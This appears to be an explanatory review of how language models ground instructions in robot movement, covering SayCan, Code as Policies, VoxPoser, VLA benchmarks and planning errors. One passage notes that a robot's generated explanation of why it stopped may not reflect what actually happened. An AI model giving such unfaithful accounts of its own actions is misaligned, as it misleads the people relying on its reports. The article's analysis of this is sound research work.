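# How language models connect text to the physical effects of robot actions

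## What it takes to connect words to a robot's movements

Some robots take typed or spoken instructions in ordinary language, which a program turns into motor commands. Many of these robots also produce text, such as a plan before they move or a prediction of what a movement will do. Text and motor commands are very different kinds of data, and the text a robot produces is not necessarily connected to how it moves. A robot can write a correct plan and then do something else, or finish the task for reasons unrelated to the plan.

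Engineers currently connect words to a robot's movements in two main ways. In the first, a single network takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) compares 22 models, most of which work this way. In the second, a general-purpose model plans the task and writes control code for the arm, as Google's Gemini 4 models do.

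### One instruction, from sentence to grasp

Suppose a person tells a robot arm, "Pick up the mug by the handle." The arm has a two-fingered gripper and a camera, which shows a mug a few centimetres ahead of the gripper with its handle pointing right. From the instruction and the image, a model writes a plan: "Move to the handle. Turn the gripper to line up with it. Close the fingers. Lift." A policy, the program that maps what the robot senses to its next motor commands, then produces a short sequence of commands all at once, called an action chunk. The chunk below has ten steps of a tenth of a second each, with invented values.

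| Step | Forward (cm) | Right (cm) | Up (cm) | Roll (°) | Pitch (°) | Yaw (°) | Gripper (1 open, 0 closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
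| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each row, three numbers specify how the gripper moves (translation), three specify how it turns (rotation), and one specifies whether the fingers open or close. Over five steps, the gripper travels 5.4 cm forward, 2.3 cm right and 4.3 cm down while turning 20 degrees. It closes on the mug's handle and lifts the mug 2.5 cm off the table, keeping it upright. A sentence describing this result is "The robot grasps the mug by the handle and lifts it." If a model writes that sentence before the arm moves, the sentence is an outcome description.

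None of the seventy numbers refers to a mug or a handle. Executing them lifts this mug only because of where it stands. If the mug were three centimetres farther left, the same chunk would close the fingers on air, and if it were farther right, the gripper might come down on the rim.

Chunks on real robots typically cover half a second to two seconds, at 10 to 50 commands a second, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026). Some run longer. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the mug task on a real arm, using a policy that planned 64 steps at 15 a second, a little over four seconds of movement. They trained it on 100 human demonstrations, half gripping the cup by the handle and half by the rim, with a finger inside the cup. The policy received no instruction, so a request could not affect which grip it used. When the task was to serve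 a cup of water to a guest, it did so acceptably in 30% of trials. Its failures included knocking the cup over and putting the gripper in the water.

### Four links that can fail

The mug case contains four separate links between text and the physical world.

One connection runs from instruction to action, so the words must affect how the robot moves. If the robot grips a mug by the handle only because every mug in its training recordings was picked up that way, the word "handle" did not affect the movement. Nobody will notice this until someone asks the robot to grip the mug by the rim.

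The state of the world also has to be put into text accurately. A plan that assumes the handle is on the right will fail if the handle is on the left, however well the arm carries it out. Models can make such errors even with good pictures. When Wu, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, real footage of cup grasps, its descriptions matched the human ones 61% of the time.

When a model writes "grip the handle" and the gripper goes to the rim, the link between plan and action has visibly failed. Even when the gripper goes to the handle, the link may be missing, because the policy might have issued the same commands after a different plan or no plan at all. Text-action agreement means only that the robot does what its text describes. Faithfulness is a stronger property, which requires the text to reflect the process that produced the action, so that changing the text's meaning changes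 the action accordingly.

Finally, the planned action has to produce the described outcome. Even if the plan is sensible and the arm follows it, the sentence "the mug is lifted" can be false because the handle was greasy. To predict the outcome correctly, a model must work out from a picture and the seventy numbers in the command what will touch what, and whether it will slip. Developers train models that read text and images on data that includes few such commands.

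A mug in the air is compatible with a fault in any of the four, which is why researchers need separate tests for them.

### The symbol grounding problem

Cognitive scientists call the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Harnad (1990), in the paper of that name, asked how symbols could mean something to the system that manipulates them, and not just to the people who read its output. His example is a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to other entries and never to a thing in the world.

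*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad raised the symbol grounding problem about symbolic AI, meaning programs that apply explicit rules to symbols based only on their shape. Harnad thought that attaching a camera and an arm to such a program would not solve the problem, because symbols must be connected to the world "in the right way", and the hard part is picking out the objects they refer to. In his proposal, a system keeps analogue copies of what reaches its sensors, learns which features separate horses from everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. It then defines further words by combining names it has already connected to the world in this way. Harnad suggested neural networks for learning the features. On this account, a robot needs something that picks out handles in camera images before it can use the word "handle".

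A model trained only on text learns from many sentences about picking up mugs, but not from recordings that pair a camera image with the motor command that followed it. The right command depends on the particular arm, the placement of the camera and the position of the mug, and people do not write such things down.

A related gap appears when models rate words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared ratings of about 4,442 words by people and by four models from OpenAI and Google. For each model and feature, they tested whether the model agreed with individual people about as well as people agree with one another. They found no evidence that the model agreed less well in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensorimotor features, such as emotional arousal. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons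 on sensory features and 2 of 20 on motor features, such as how much a person experiences something through actions of the hand or torso.

Those models are old now, and training can narrow the gap. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of words. The correlation between the model's and people's arrangements of English words by sensory and motor features rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training in a question-and-answer format improved the model's ratings far less. Both methods used people's ratings of words, which include no motor commands.

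The best reply to the dictionary argument is that text contains a lot of usable information about how the physical world is structured, because the people who wrote it live there. Harnad (2025) maintains in *Language writ large* that language models lack direct sensorimotor grounding, but even he suggests that constraints inherent in language at very large scale help explain why the models do so well.

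Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained a small simulated agent in BabyAI, a grid world of coloured balls, boxes and keys with six possible moves. The agent's network started with no information about what any word meant, so everything it encoded about an instruction came from learning to act on it. For each of 108 instructions, they listed the 15 others that the network represented most similarly, and they did the same for text-trained models. The agent's lists overlapped with those of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek by about 70%, compared with 13% for random vectors.

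This is evidence of shared structure, though the structure is coarser than one would expect from the headline figure. The nearest neighbour matched only about 5% of the time, and the overlap grew almost in proportion to the length of the list. That is roughly the pattern to expect if both kinds of model sort the sentences into the same groups of about twenty but have little in common within each group. Each verb phrase appears in eighteen sentences, so grouping by verb alone would produce nearly the same pattern. A model seems able to learn from text which requests call for similar behaviour, at least among 108 simple ones. A grid world with six moves cannot test whether it also learns how far to move a gripper.

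### Policies, demonstrations and the models behind them

Most robot developers therefore start with a model that has learned from text and images, and add recordings of movement. In a simplified form of the notation that Kadam and Parsa use, a policy is a probability distribution

π(A | I, ℓ, q), with A = (a₁, a₂, …, a_H).

Here I stands for the camera images, ℓ for the instruction and q for the robot's measured state, such as its joint positions. A is the action chunk and H is the number of steps in it. In the mug example, H is 10 and each a is one row of the table.

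The usual way to obtain a policy is imitation learning. A person steers the arm through a task many times by remote control while a computer records the images and commands. Training then adjusts the policy to give high probability to the chunks the person produced, by maximising the sum of log π(A | I, ℓ, q) over the demonstrations. *Pri4R* (2026) describes this method, also known as behavioural cloning, as the typical recipe for robot policies that take instructions.

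The training objective rewards a policy for matching the demonstrator's commands and has no separate term for the meaning of the words. If the image alone is enough to predict the next command, the policy can score perfectly in training while ignoring the instruction ℓ. A shortcut is a cue that a policy follows instead of the instruction's meaning.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about it. Developers often make one by adding image input to a language model. This can take relatively little image data because training on text alone already gives a model useful expectations about the visual world, as *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports.

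A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a VLM. Developers train the VLM further on robot demonstrations until it outputs action chunks. It produces these either as tokens, the units it uses to write text, or through an added module that outputs continuous values. π₀, a well-known VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. Developers hope that what the VLM learned about mugs and handles from the web will carry over to movement.

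A world model predicts what will follow from the present observation and a planned action, either as video frames or as a compressed numerical state. From the mug image and the table of commands, it might predict a mug in the air or a mug on its side. Failed attempts are useful training data because a world model has to predict the results of bad actions too. Wu, Tian and colleagues trained theirs on the human demonstrations and on their policy's successes and failures.

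### LIBERO and what a success rate measures

LIBERO, the most widely reported VLA benchmark, is a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, mostly on a tabletop or in a kitchen. Liu, Zhu and colleagues originally built it, in *LIBERO* (2023), to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Each task comes with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing, which is the spatial arrangement in the first, the objects in the second and the goal in the third. The other 100 tasks mix these variations, and researchers often report results separately for a set of ten longer ones.

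The simulator determines success by checking logical conditions on the state of the world. For an instruction to put a bowl on a plate, the condition is On(bowl, plate). Other conditions include In(A, B) and Open(X). A trial succeeds once every condition for the task is true, and the success rate is the share of trials that succeed. This makes scoring easy and consistent, but the score depends on where things end up. On(mug, plate) is true whether the arm carried the mug by the handle or by the rim, and whether or not the instruction influenced the policy. Tests on real arms can use stricter criteria, but they tend to have few trials. In a run of 20, one extra failure lowers the success rate by five percentage points.

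Leading models now score between 97% and 99% on LIBERO. Such scores usually measure performance in distribution, meaning in situations like those in the training data. Performance can be far worse out of distribution, when the test differs from the training data in some way that matters. Kadam and Parsa report that π₀ and OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, both score above 90% on the standard tasks but fall to 0% in a variant called LIBERO-PRO when objects are moved slightly from their training positions. A later model, π₀.₅, still scores 38% on one suite. In another variant, LIBERO-Plus, changing the camera angle or starting pose cuts success from about 95% to under 30%.

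How much a change reduces performance depends on what changes and on the system. Wu, Tian and colleagues tested a cup-grasping system that adds a world model and a VLM to the policy, and its performance fell only slightly when they used objects of other colours and sizes or a different table cover. Instructions can also fall outside the training distribution, even in a familiar scene. If every mug demonstration ends with a grip on the handle, a policy told to "pick up the mug by the rim" may well grip the handle anyway.

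## Planning with a list of skills or with generated code

One way to turn an instruction into robot movement is to have a language model work out what to do and separate controllers move the robot. The model must then output something the controllers can use. In the best-known early system, this was the name of a skill from a fixed list. In later systems, the model wrote a program or a description of where the gripper should and should not go.

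### SayCan and the choice of the next skill

If someone tells a kitchen robot that they have spilled a drink, a language model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot cannot operate one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system that restricts the model to things the robot can do at that moment.

The robot has a list of skills. Each one has a short label such as "find a sponge", a policy that carries it out, and a function that estimates how likely the policy is to succeed from the present state. SayCan picks a skill as follows:

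1. The language model receives the instruction and the steps chosen so far. It does not write freely. For every label on the list, the system computes how probable the model finds that label as the next step.
2. A value function estimates, for every label, the probability that the skill would succeed if the robot started it now.
3. The system multiplies the two numbers and selects the skill with the highest product.
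4. The robot runs that skill's policy. The system adds the label to the prompt and starts again, until the model's choice is "done".

As a formula, the chosen skill is

k* = argmax_k P(d_k | ℓ) · P(c_k | s, d_k),

where ℓ is the instruction together with the steps so far, d_k is the label of skill k, s is the present state, and c_k is the event that the skill succeeds. Ahn and colleagues justify the product with a simplifying assumption. A skill that succeeds advances the task with a probability equal to the language score, and a skill that fails does not advance it at all.

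The value function comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and later rewards count as much as early ones, the value of a state is the probability of succeeding from it.

Suppose the instruction is "Bring me my mug", and the robot is at the far end of the kitchen with no mug in view. The numbers below are invented.

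| Skill | Language score | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.022 |
| Find the mug | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Pick up the glass | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

"Pick up the mug" sounds most like what the person wants, but the gripper cannot reach a mug across the room, so "Find the mug" gets the highest combined score. Once the robot is in front of the mug, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85 and the language score to 0.80. Their product is then 0.68, and the robot reaches for the mug.

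The language model receives no image, so the scene affects the plan only through one number per skill, the chance that the skill will succeed. This can produce odd choices. If the robot has found the mug but a box half hides it, the chance of picking it up might be 0.15. With the language scores in the table, "Pick up the mug" then scores 0.083, lower than "Go to the table", which is easy but does not help.

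In the actual robot, only some of these estimates were learned. For placing objects, Ahn and colleagues scripted the movement and based the estimate on the state of the gripper. For navigation, they based the estimate on distance.

The researchers tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, using Google's language model PaLM. Human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions successfully. Without the value function, 67% of the plans were correct, but the researchers did not measure how often the robot could carry them out. In a real office kitchen, 81% of SayCan's plans were correct, and the robot carried out 60% of the instructions successfully.

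Ahn and colleagues write that grounding the model nearly doubled performance. The value function raised the share of good plans by 17 percentage points, halving the share of bad ones. Much of this gain came from instructions given when the task was already partly done, where a good plan depends on the current state. SayCan planned 7 of these 11 instructions correctly, compared with 2 for the version without a value function. The two versions did equally well on plainly worded instructions that spelled out what to do.

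The robot completed none of the 101 tasks when the researchers bypassed the language model and gave the full instruction directly to the robot's trained policy. After they added skills for opening and closing drawers, the system planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

SayCan ties text to action fairly tightly, because the selected label determines which skill runs. One policy handles all the skills for picking up objects and takes the label as its instruction, so the robot does the right thing only if the policy follows the label. The tie is also coarse. If someone asks the robot to pick up the mug by the handle, SayCan selects "Pick up the mug", and the robot uses whatever grip the policy has learned.

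### Reporting results back to the planner

SayCan adds each chosen label to the prompt as if the step had worked. If the robot drops the mug, the prompt still lists "Pick up the mug" as a completed step, and only the value function can react to the drop.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added the missing information as text. After each skill, a success detector added a line to the prompt saying whether the skill had worked, and an object recogniser added a list of what was in view. In some versions, the model could also ask a person a question. The language model needed no further training, because it was only continuing a longer prompt. In one demonstration, a robot failed to lift a purple block that the researchers had made too heavy. After a person typed that it was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

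The main test ran 120 trials with SayCan's robot and kitchen, and people disrupted some of them to make a skill fail. SayCan alone succeeded in 30.8% of trials. Success reports raised this to 48.7%, and adding object descriptions raised it to 60.4%. SayCan's 30.8% is well below its earlier 74% because the tasks were different and many trials were disrupted. Feedback helped most in the disrupted trials, where success on tasks that combined driving and handling objects rose from 0% to 75%.

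People supplied the object descriptions in those kitchen trials, so the 60.4% figure depends on something being able to describe the state of the world accurately in words. A second test, with an arm on a tabletop, used automatic detectors for both kinds of feedback. The baseline, which detected objects only once, at the start, succeeded in 20% of runs. Updated object lists alone raised this to 45%, success reports alone to 40%, and the two together to 90%. Each of the two tasks was run only ten times, but the gap is large.

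A plan may not depend on the facts in the prompt. Huang and colleagues found that the planner sometimes failed to use the feedback and output skills for objects that were not there.

### Generated programs

A model that plans with a list of skills can follow "move the can a bit to the right" only if someone has built a skill for that kind of movement. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the model instead writes a short Python program for each instruction. Engineers first provide functions for finding objects and moving the robot. The prompt names these functions and shows a few instructions with matching programs. The model then writes a program for the new instruction, and the computer runs it. If the program calls a function that does not exist, the system has the model write that function too.

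For the mug, such a program might look like this:

```
while not holding("mug"):
    open_gripper()
    move_gripper_to(find("handle of the mug"))
    close_gripper()
lift(metres=0.10)
```

The program gets the mug's position from the function `find`, which runs an object detector on the camera image each time the program calls it. Because the program contains no coordinates for the mug, it still works if someone moves the mug, unlike the fixed action chunk in the first section. If the first grasp misses, the loop tries again.

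The program also allows finer control than a skill label. Replacing "handle" with "rim" sends the gripper to a different place, as long as the detector can tell the two apart. Such code is faithful almost by definition, because the computer executes the text itself, so changing what the program means changes the commands. The functions it calls can still return wrong results. For example, `find` may return the position of a teapot's handle instead of the intended one, and `holding` may return true when the gripper is empty.

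The model also has to turn vague words into numbers. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, it shifted a block by 0.1 for "a bit to the right" and by 0.3 for "toward the left". That is a sensible reading of "a bit", but the system doesn't check whether 0.1 suits the particular table.

On simulated tasks with coloured blocks and bowls, Liang and colleagues compared the method with CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and with a language model that planned in ordinary sentences. On multi-step tasks with new instructions and new objects, the generated programs succeeded 80% of the time, the sentence planner 64% and CLIPort 0%. On tasks that required geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, the programs succeeded 62% of the time, again with new instructions and objects. The sentence planner could not do these tasks because they require exact positions. On geometric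 tasks like those in its training, CLIPort succeeded 97% of the time and the programs 89%.

A generated program can refer only to what its functions can detect and command only what they can do. Liang and colleagues note that no perception model at the time could detect whether a path was "bumpy", so a program could not respond to a complaint about a bumpy path. If `close_gripper` has no setting for force, a program cannot adjust the grip when told to hold the mug gently. The system also treats every instruction as feasible, because it has no counterpart to SayCan's value function.

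One of their examples is relevant to whether a robot's explanations can be trusted. The robot moves until its detector finds a banana. A person then asks why it stopped, and the model writes a line of code that makes the robot say it stopped because it saw a banana. This explanation fits the earlier program, which is in the prompt. But the example includes no record of what happened during the run, so the model would probably have written the same line if the robot had stopped for another reason, such as its motors losing power.

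### Maps and constraints for a motion planner

Programs like the mug example depend on ready-made movements such as `move_gripper_to`. Alternatively, the model can write code that defines what makes a movement good, and a conventional planner can then find a movement that meets that definition.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *VoxPoser*, divided the robot's workspace into a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 small cells. For an instruction such as "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", GPT-4 writes code that locates the drawer handle and the vase and then fills in the grid. Cells near the handle get high values and cells near the vase get low ones. The cost of a path is

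F = −Σ_j V(p_j),

where p_j is the cell the gripper occupies at step j and V is the value of that cell. A motion planner searches for a low-cost path, the robot takes the first step, and the planner computes a new path from the latest image five times a second. Further maps can specify the gripper's rotation and speed, and whether it is open or closed. The code stays the same during each part of the task, so the planner can react quickly without calling GPT-4 again.

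VoxPoser succeeded in 88% of trials on five everyday tasks, each run ten times on a real robot arm. A language model that chose the settings for predefined movements succeeded in 24%. When people moved objects during the task, the rates fell to 70% and 0%.

An instruction loses some of its meaning when it is turned into a map. "Watch out for the vase" becomes a penalty that the planner weighs against reaching the handle, and reaching the handle counts twice as much. The map also doesn't represent how a door will respond to a push. In simulation, VoxPoser's paths opened a door 6.7% of the time. After the robot practised near those paths for less than three minutes and learned a model of how its actions changed the scene, success rose to 88.3%. The text had guided the robot to roughly the right movement, but the robot had to learn the effects of contact through practice.

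*ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the grid with a few numbered points on the objects. Vision models propose the points, and the system draws them on the camera image. GPT-4o receives this image and the instruction, divides the task into stages, and writes small functions that express constraints on how the points should relate. A constraint is satisfied when its function returns zero or less. Some constraints must hold at the end of a stage, such as the gripper being at the handle, and others throughout it, such as the mug staying upright.

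Take a point r on the mug's rim and a point b on its side, directly below r when the mug is upright. A function that keeps the mug level could be

f(r, b) = √((x_r − x_b)² + (y_r − y_b)²) − 0.01 ≤ 0,

with distances in metres. It allows r to drift at most one centimetre sideways relative to b. If the points are 10 cm apart, this permits a tilt of about six degrees. GPT-4o writes only the arithmetic. A tracker supplies the actual coordinates 20 times a second, and an optimiser finds gripper positions that satisfy the functions, about ten times a second.

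Across seven tasks with ten trials each, ReKep succeeded 44.3% of the time when the models wrote the constraints and 68.6% when people did. The difference of about 24 percentage points roughly measures the failures that arose between the instruction and the constraints, for example when GPT-4o referred to the wrong point. The remaining failures, about 31% of trials, occurred even with constraints written by people. Overall, the tracker caused the largest share of errors, often because something blocked the camera's view of a point.

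The constraints can refer only to points that the vision models propose, and the system discards any candidate within 8 cm of another. The handle of an ordinary mug is less than 8 cm from the nearest part of the rim, so one of them may have no numbered point for GPT-4o to use. The optimiser also assumes that whatever the gripper holds moves rigidly with it, and no constraint on the points can express that the handle is greasy.

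### Agents that write and revise robot code

In all these systems, the model wrote its code once for each task or stage and did not revise it to improve it. By 2026, researchers were using general-purpose agents, which are models that work through many steps, run the code they write and correct it. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes NVIDIA's announcements at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in November 2026. NVIDIA calls the use of frontier agents to write interpretable code for physical robots "agentic robotics".

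Generating code still leaves the problem of physical grounding, which *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation, identifies as the central bottleneck. Code consists of discrete symbols, while a robot's movement is continuous, partly random, and sensitive to calibration and contact. In the mug program, `move_gripper_to` hides nearly all of this from the model. *CaP-X* (2026) tested how much such functions matter by giving 12 models different sets of them. The models succeeded more often with high-level functions designed by people than when they had to build the same behaviour from more basic ones. A generated program's success is therefore partly due to the engineers who wrote the functions. *CaP-X* also presents an agent that comes close to human reliability on several tasks without extra training.

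Agents can reduce this dependence by practising. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a coding agent tries a program on the real robot and revises it. When it needs more information, it can request a demonstration or run a simulation. The researchers then freeze the program and test it in 30 trials, with no agent or person involved. Freezing the program avoids repeated calls to a large model during a task, which would slow the robot down, and lets an engineer read the exact text that controls the robot.

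A frozen program can handle only the situations its code covers. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), coding agents instead build a collection of tested tools over many trials. While the robot is working, a frontier model chooses a tool and its settings, waits for the tool to finish, and then decides again. This makes it easier to respond to surprises, but the robot's behavior then depends on the model's choices as well as the code.

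General models can also control an arm without a specialised policy. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can complete manipulation tasks by looking at images and choosing positions and gripper commands. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap arm with paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. It produced an impressive one after five attempts.

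Results are harder to compare when some agents practice first. In simulation, some agents explore a task beforehand, reset the scene without limit, and edit their script until it works. 机器之心's *具身RSI的真假之争* (2026), a Chinese article on whether such robots really improve themselves, compares this to reloading a saved video game. A high score after many resets shows that an agent can find a program that works for that task. It is weaker evidence that the agent could connect a new instruction to a new scene on the first attempt, as a robot must when someone asks it for a mug.

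### Agents that use a VLA as a tool

Agents can also use a learned policy to control the robot's movements. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, introduced at CoRL, is a world action model, which predicts how its actions will change the scene. Agents can call it through a programming interface to run skills in sequence and recover from errors. This resembles SayCan with a much larger and more flexible set of skills. According to Docca, GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations of those tasks. That is a lenient measure, but its average success rate was 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five.

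SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B, which the Chinese company SenseTime released on November 25, 2026, chooses whether to call a VLA or write code to control the arm. It adjusts its approach based on the result. It scored 34.7 on the simulated tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to DoNews' *商汤发布机器人视觉语言模型SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B正式版* (2026). A preview version had scored about 10.

*RoboDojo* (2026) combines simulated and real-robot tests and has 60 tasks covering 24 basic operations. Models score far lower on it than on LIBERO. In July 2026, a VLA described in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* set a record with an average score of 20.07, up from 13.07. Xiaomi lists the same model's success rate as 13.93%, so the score presumably gives credit for partly finished tasks. If the ratio of success rate to score is the same for SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B, it completes roughly a quarter of its trials. Combining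 code with a VLA works better than Xiaomi's VLA alone, but most attempts probably still fail.

An agent can also change what a VLA does while the VLA is running. In *Recursive Harness Distillation Across Agents for Robot Manipulation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept a VLA's parameters fixed and let an agent rewrite the VLA's instruction, direct its attention to part of the image, or alter its motor commands for up to five steps. GPT-6 Astra first worked with the VLA itself and wrote a playbook of advice. A cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then ran the robot with this playbook, and Astra revised the playbook after reviewing Luna's attempts.

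On 48 simulated trials, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 succeeded 41.7% of the time alone and 43.8% with Luna's help. The first version of the playbook lowered success to 31.3%. The revised version raised it to 66.7%, and Astra reached 79.2% with the same playbook. When Luna wrote and revised its own playbook, success was 22.9%.

The results on a real arm were more extreme. The VLA π₀.₅, trained further on 50 demonstrations of each of three tasks, succeeded in 37.3% of 75 trials. With Luna intervening but no playbook, it failed every time. Luna could always have changed nothing, so its interventions turned successes into failures. The arm kept ending up slightly off target, and rewriting the instruction or redirecting attention did not reliably correct this. With a playbook that Astra had adapted to the robot, success rose to 64.0%. Astra and Luna could already interpret the tasks, but they had to learn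 how this particular VLA responded to words and corrections.

Kim and colleagues also disabled each kind of intervention, one at a time, in the simulated tasks. Success fell most when Luna could not rewrite the instruction. This suggests that the wording affected GR00T's actions, although the drop may also reflect the unchanged playbook, which presumably still included edits that Luna could no longer make. The wording did not affect the actions reliably, and an instruction to open the gripper sometimes produced commands to close it. The playbook therefore called for agents to inspect the VLA's proposed commands and correct them directly when necessary.

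## How language-based plans fail

A robot can follow its plan exactly and still fail because the plan is wrong. Researchers study these errors by running written plans in a simulator that stores what each action requires and what it changes. If a step is to take a mug out of a closed cupboard, the simulator rejects it and records the type of error.

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) tested 18 language models this way in two household simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. The models received the starting state as text, so none of the errors came from misreading an image. The table shows the percentage of plans with each error for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering.

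| Error | BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o | BEHAVIOR, o1-preview | VirtualHome, GPT-4o | VirtualHome, o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 36 | 6 | 15.1 | 12.1 |
| Wrong order | 9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Unnecessary step | 0 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Action the object does not allow | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Invented object or action | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 11.5 |

A stronger model can reduce one kind of error without reducing the others. On BEHAVIOR, o1-preview left out far fewer steps than GPT-4o and completed 81% of the tasks, compared with 47% for GPT-4o. On VirtualHome, it left out nearly as many steps as GPT-4o and invented objects or actions much more often.

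### Missing and misordered steps

An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before the robot can perform it. People rarely mention them, because anyone who hears "get the mug" will open the cupboard first. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) describes a task in which a robot must move a power strip to safety before watering a plant. GPT-4o mini identified an electrical hazard in all 100 runs. In 52 of them, the model's plan had the robot put the power strip down in a new place without first picking it up. All 52 runs failed the safety check, and in 32 of them the robot watered the plant anyway.

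One remedy is to have a conventional program do the planning. In LLM+P, a method from 2023, engineers write down each action's preconditions and effects in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The language model only translates the task into PDDL. A symbolic planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, using each action only where its preconditions hold.

Suppose the goal is On(mug, table), the mug is in a closed cupboard, and the gripper is holding a plate. Taking the mug requires an open cupboard and an empty gripper, so the planner must first find actions that make both facts true. The resulting plan is to put down the plate, open the cupboard, take the mug, and put it on the table. If the engineers' rules are right, the plan cannot leave out a necessary step.

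Errors can still enter when a language model translates a task into a formal language. *LookPlanGraph* (2025) reports PDDL files in which the model had put a carton inside a floor or used a relation that the planner had no definition for. A planner can reject some of these files, but it cannot detect that a valid goal is wrong. When Li and colleagues gave models the task "serve a meal", every model wrote a goal with the chicken on the table instead of on a plate. A symbolic planner given that goal would have produced a valid plan for putting the chicken directly on the table.

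Language models have become much better at planning without a symbolic planner, as long as someone writes out the rules. PlanBench, an early standard test set from 2022, includes block-stacking tasks with at most five blocks that need at most 16 steps. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solves about 97% of PlanBench tasks with or without a symbolic planner. A system that includes a planner raised the weaker GPT-5-mini's success rate from 76.6% to 91.6%.

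*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, Gemini still solved 231, so it did not depend much on familiar words.

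Those prompts listed every precondition, but household instructions do not. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) described 100 cooking tasks to six models in ordinary language and asked for complete plans, which required about 27 actions on average. At least one action had an unmet precondition in 74% of GPT-5.4's plans, 85% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Each model then checked its draft against a list of common mistakes. The share of plans with an unmet precondition fell to 63% for GPT-5.4 and 47% for Claude, but rose to 68% for Gemini.

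### Steps the robot cannot perform

Some plans include steps that the robot cannot perform, whatever comes before them. In *From Language to Action* (2026), many models told to put all the objects away on a shelf tried to move a large television there. In one *LookPlanGraph* task, GPT-4o planned for the robot to carry a sack while collecting leaves. That would have been quicker, but the robot could not do it.

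*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 1,128 simulated tasks, using images as well as text. In a sample of GPT-4o's failed runs on household tasks, 22% of the errors were invalid actions and 23% were missing steps.

The usual remedy is execution feedback, as in Inner Monologue. *Towards Zero-Knowledge Task Planning via a Language-based Approach* (2026) describes a system that sends the model a standard message when an object is out of reach, out of view or nonexistent, and the model uses the message to revise its plan. When Yang and colleagues removed feedback from basic household tasks, the success rate fell by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

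Feedback comes only after the robot has attempted a bad step. The attempt is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot might pull a television off its stand. SayCan avoids this problem by estimating each skill's chance of success and ruling out those likely to fail before the robot moves.

### Objects that are not in the scene

Language models seldom invent objects when the scene contains everything the task requires, but they do so much more often when the request does not match the scene. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) altered prompts from an existing benchmark to create such mismatches. In the most severe version, they removed every object the task needed, so the right response was to set no goal. They measured what share of the objects in each model's answer was missing from the scene.

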